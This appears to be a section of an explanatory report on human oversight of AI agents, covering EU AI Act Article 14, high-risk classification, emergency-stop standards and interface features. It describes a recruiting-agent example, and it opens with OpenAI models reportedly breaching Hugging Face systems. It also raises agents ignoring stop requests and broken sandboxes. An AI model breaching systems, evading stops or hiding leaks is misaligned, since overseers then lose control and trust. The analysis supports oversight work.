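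Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before announcing it on 16 July, but did not know who was behind it (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials that OpenAI's investigation had turned up. OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

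## What laws and standards ask of control interfaces

Most developers have added stop buttons, permission prompts and traces to their agents by choice. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will make some controls compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its work.

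Suppose the office manager's company advertises a job and receives 600 applications. It buys an agent that scores them, picks 20 people to interview and emails rejections to the other 580. The company assigns a recruiter to oversee the agent. The agent's developer is the provider, and the company is the deployer.

### Article 14, point by point

The current text on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and both kinds must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article lists five things that the recruiter must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

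Under point (a), the recruiter must be able to learn what the agent can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies. If the agent reads scanned documents badly, the provider should tell her. The display should also make it easy to notice that all 35 scanned applications scored zero.

Under point (b), the provider must enable the recruiter to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically on a machine's output. This awareness may not help much, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of the risks weren't more careful than the rest.

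Point (c) requires that the recruiter can interpret the output correctly. For example, she needs to know whether a score of 62 means that an applicant meets 62 percent of the job's requirements or ranks above 62 percent of the other applicants.

Under point (d), the recruiter must be able to disregard, override or reverse the agent's output, or decide not to use the agent at all. She can reverse a rejection after the agent has emailed it, but she can't unsend the email. If the agent sent each rejection as soon as it scored the application, she would have very little time to override it, so it would be better to hold the emails until she has reviewed the list.

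Point (e) requires that she can intervene in the agent's operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article sets no time limit and doesn't specify whether the halt must work regardless of what the model does. But if the model can ignore a stop request, the provider would struggle to defend that request as a procedure for halting the system. Halting in a safe state would also need some preparation, such as keeping a record of which applicants have already received a rejection.

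An extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Separate confirmation matters because several people can make the same mistake, as Citibank's three approvers did on the same form.

### Which agents count as high-risk

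Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, or its provider may intend it for a use listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act.

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area are high-risk. The table applies the draft guidelines to some examples.

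| What the provider intends the agent for | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying shared folders | No | Annex III doesn't list it |
| Scoring job applicants | Yes | Annex III lists recruitment |
| Judging people's creditworthiness | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Judging only companies' creditworthiness | No | The listed use covers people |
| Any office task, with no clear limits | Yes | The provider hasn't excluded recruitment and other listed uses |

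The last row could affect many products. Under the draft, the European Commission would treat an agent as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent ranking job applicants. Because the classification depends on the provider's intention, a general office agent could be high-risk even if the office manager only uses it to sort files. If the provider clearly excludes recruitment and her company uses the agent for it anyway, the company may take on the provider's legal duties.

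Providers can't avoid the high-risk classification by adding a permission prompt, since the European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. They also can't avoid it by dividing the scoring among several agents, because the draft treats agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system. Some narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, unless the system profiles people.

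The Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When the rules apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) to systems with a use listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) to those that are high-risk because of product safety law.

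Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Developers update agents often, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

### Could a terminal command satisfy Article 14?

Article 14 allows a procedure similar to a stop button, so its wording doesn't rule out a terminal command. It is harder to tell whether the person overseeing the system can use the command.

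An administrator overseeing an agent on a server could probably stop it if she has a login and knows the command, but a recruiter who has never opened a terminal probably couldn't. The provider could give the recruiter a button that runs the same command, or the company could ask an administrator to run it for her. But if the agent sends a rejection email every two seconds, it would send another 300 during a ten-minute wait for the administrator.

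The command also has to leave the agent in a safe state. A "kill" command may not do this if it ends the process before the harness has recorded the latest emails.

A terminal could also satisfy point (e) but fail point (c), if the recruiter can stop the agent but can't understand its scores in the log. A panel with clear scores could still fail point (e) if its stop button only sends the model a request. A script that stops the agent automatically would help with either interface, but it couldn't replace the recruiter, because Article 14 requires oversight by people.

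### What emergency stops on machines require

The rules for stopping industrial machinery are more exact. ISO 13850, an international standard for emergency stops, covers where the controls should be, which commands they override and how a machine may restart.

The standard requires an easily reachable emergency stop at each control station, unless a risk assessment shows it isn't needed there, and anywhere else the assessment calls for one. Anyone standing beside a conveyor belt can press the red button, but an operator's colleagues may have no access to the agent's controls. Software could come closer to the machine rule by letting anyone in the office pause the agent but only the office manager resume it.

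An emergency stop on a machine must be available at all times and override all other functions. An agent's harness can similarly act on a stop before any queued message, but it can't recall requests that other services have already accepted. An agent whose work is spread over several companies' computers has no exact equivalent to cutting a machine's power.

After an emergency stop, the machine must stay stopped until someone resets the control by hand. The reset only permits a restart, which needs a separate action. In Claude Code, by contrast, queued messages can restart the agent after an interrupt. Under a similar reset rule, Claude Code would hold those messages until the user chose to resume.

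ISO 13850 requires measures to keep people from confusing active and inactive emergency stops on portable controls. A phone app should likewise show when it has lost its connection and can't stop the agent.

The standard treats an emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, and a stop button should have the same role on an agent that can do serious harm with a single action.

Article 14 won't apply directly to AI in machinery, such as factory robots. The European Parliament and Council moved these systems to the EU's machinery law. The Commission has to add corresponding AI requirements to that law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

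### Six interface features that regulators could require

Article 14 leaves most of the interface design to the provider. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose that regulators require particular interface features. They analysed 22 systems from research papers, product releases and open-source projects, and grouped the interface elements into six patterns.

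| Pattern | What it offers the user | A difficulty the researchers note |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A record of what the agent does and why | The stated reasoning may not reflect the model's actual process |
| Control transfer | Ways to interrupt the agent or take over | The system has to deal with actions already in progress |
| Watch mode | Direct supervision on sensitive sites, where the agent also collects less information | A user who is watching may not be paying attention |
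| Custom rules | A say in how the agent acts and when it asks for approval | Rules can be ambiguous |
| Editable memory | A way to correct or delete what the agent has stored | Developers may hide the option deep in the settings |
| Sandbox status | A sign that the agent is confined to an isolated environment, and whether anything has leaked out | A poor measure could make a broken sandbox look healthy |

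Governments already regulate some interface features, such as the unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Feng and colleagues argue that such rules can also force changes to the underlying system. For instance, a developer who has to display the condition of a sandbox first has to find a way to measure it.

Feng and colleagues advise regulators to start with the features that developers have least reason to build, which seems a sensible use of limited regulatory effort. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because it makes the product easier to use, but few show whether the sandbox is intact. Feng and colleagues also want rules for the popular features, in case developers later remove them for convenience or under market pressure.

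Their sandbox example looks more urgent since the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI's staff had alerts beforehand, so a status display might not have prevented it. The study of 22 systems doesn't show whether such displays prevent harm, because it catalogued features without measuring their effects.

### Should the law prescribe how people supervise agents?

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that it was too early to require specific interaction patterns. It said that requiring people to approve every action, for example, would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants the focus to be on whether people can monitor agents and intervene.

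None of the six patterns requires approval of every action, so Anthropic's example is not an argument against them. The disagreement is about whether the law should specify features at all.

The best argument for Anthropic's view is that a product can have a required feature and still be unsafe. In Anthropic's own study, testers saw a permission prompt and still approved most of the dangerous commands. If the law required the recruiter to approve each of the 580 rejections, she might well click through them without reading. A detailed rule could also require a design that researchers later find doesn't work.

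However, Anthropic sells agents and would have to comply with any such rule. Its evidence also comes largely from software development, which it acknowledges is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the work before releasing it. A recruiter has no comparable test for whether an agent has rejected the right people. Anthropic suggests trust in agents may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking takes more effort. Several Annex III uses, such as credit scoring, seem closer to these fields than to coding.

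A general duty to keep people "in a position to intervene" is also hard to enforce, because a provider could claim that almost any interface meets it. A requirement for a stop button is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check in a few minutes whether the button halts the agent. Feng and colleagues recommend that national AI safety institutes and outside evaluators test whether required features exist and behave as expected.

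In a book chapter he posted as a preprint in July 2026, Herrmann argues that the ability to intervene should be a design requirement. An interface would have to let users view selected parts of an automated process and show them what they can do about a problem. Users shouldn't need to monitor the system in detail, and if they have to intervene routinely, he thinks the organisation should replace or reconfigure it.

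Under Herrmann's proposal, the recruiter could reject one of the agent's decisions, change it, or temporarily adjust the rule behind it. She could also try lowering the pass mark from 70 to 65 to see which other applicants would get an interview before deciding whether to use the new mark. Article 14 doesn't clearly require this much. Point (e) refers to intervening or interrupting, so a provider might argue that a plain stop button is enough. Herrmann supports his proposal with existing literature and examples, so researchers would still need to test whether people intervene better with such an interface.

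### Testing whether oversight works

A good interface doesn't guarantee good oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues: the person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own behaviour, and the motivation to do the job properly. An inspector can test the stop button and examine the display before a product goes on sale, but whether the person overseeing the agent is exhausted or bored depends mostly on that person and their employer.

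Faas and colleagues held workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about learning where the AI was weak and focusing on borderline cases. This supports Anthropic's doubts about approving every action, although people with more time might have found checking everything less frustrating.

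A more direct test is to plant errors and count how many of them people catch. A reliable test needs many errors. Even if people caught all 30 errors in a test, the true miss rate could be nearly 10 percent, using a 95 percent confidence limit and assuming that the errors are independent. People may also be more careful when they know they are being tested, and a test with 50 applications may not show how they perform with 600.

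Regulators could inspect the controls that are easy to check, such as whether a stop control works whatever the model does. They could also require deployers to test their own staff with planted errors. For example, the recruiter's company could swap the scores of ten strong and ten weak applicants, count how many swaps she notices in a normal working day, and restore the correct scores before the agent sends any emails.
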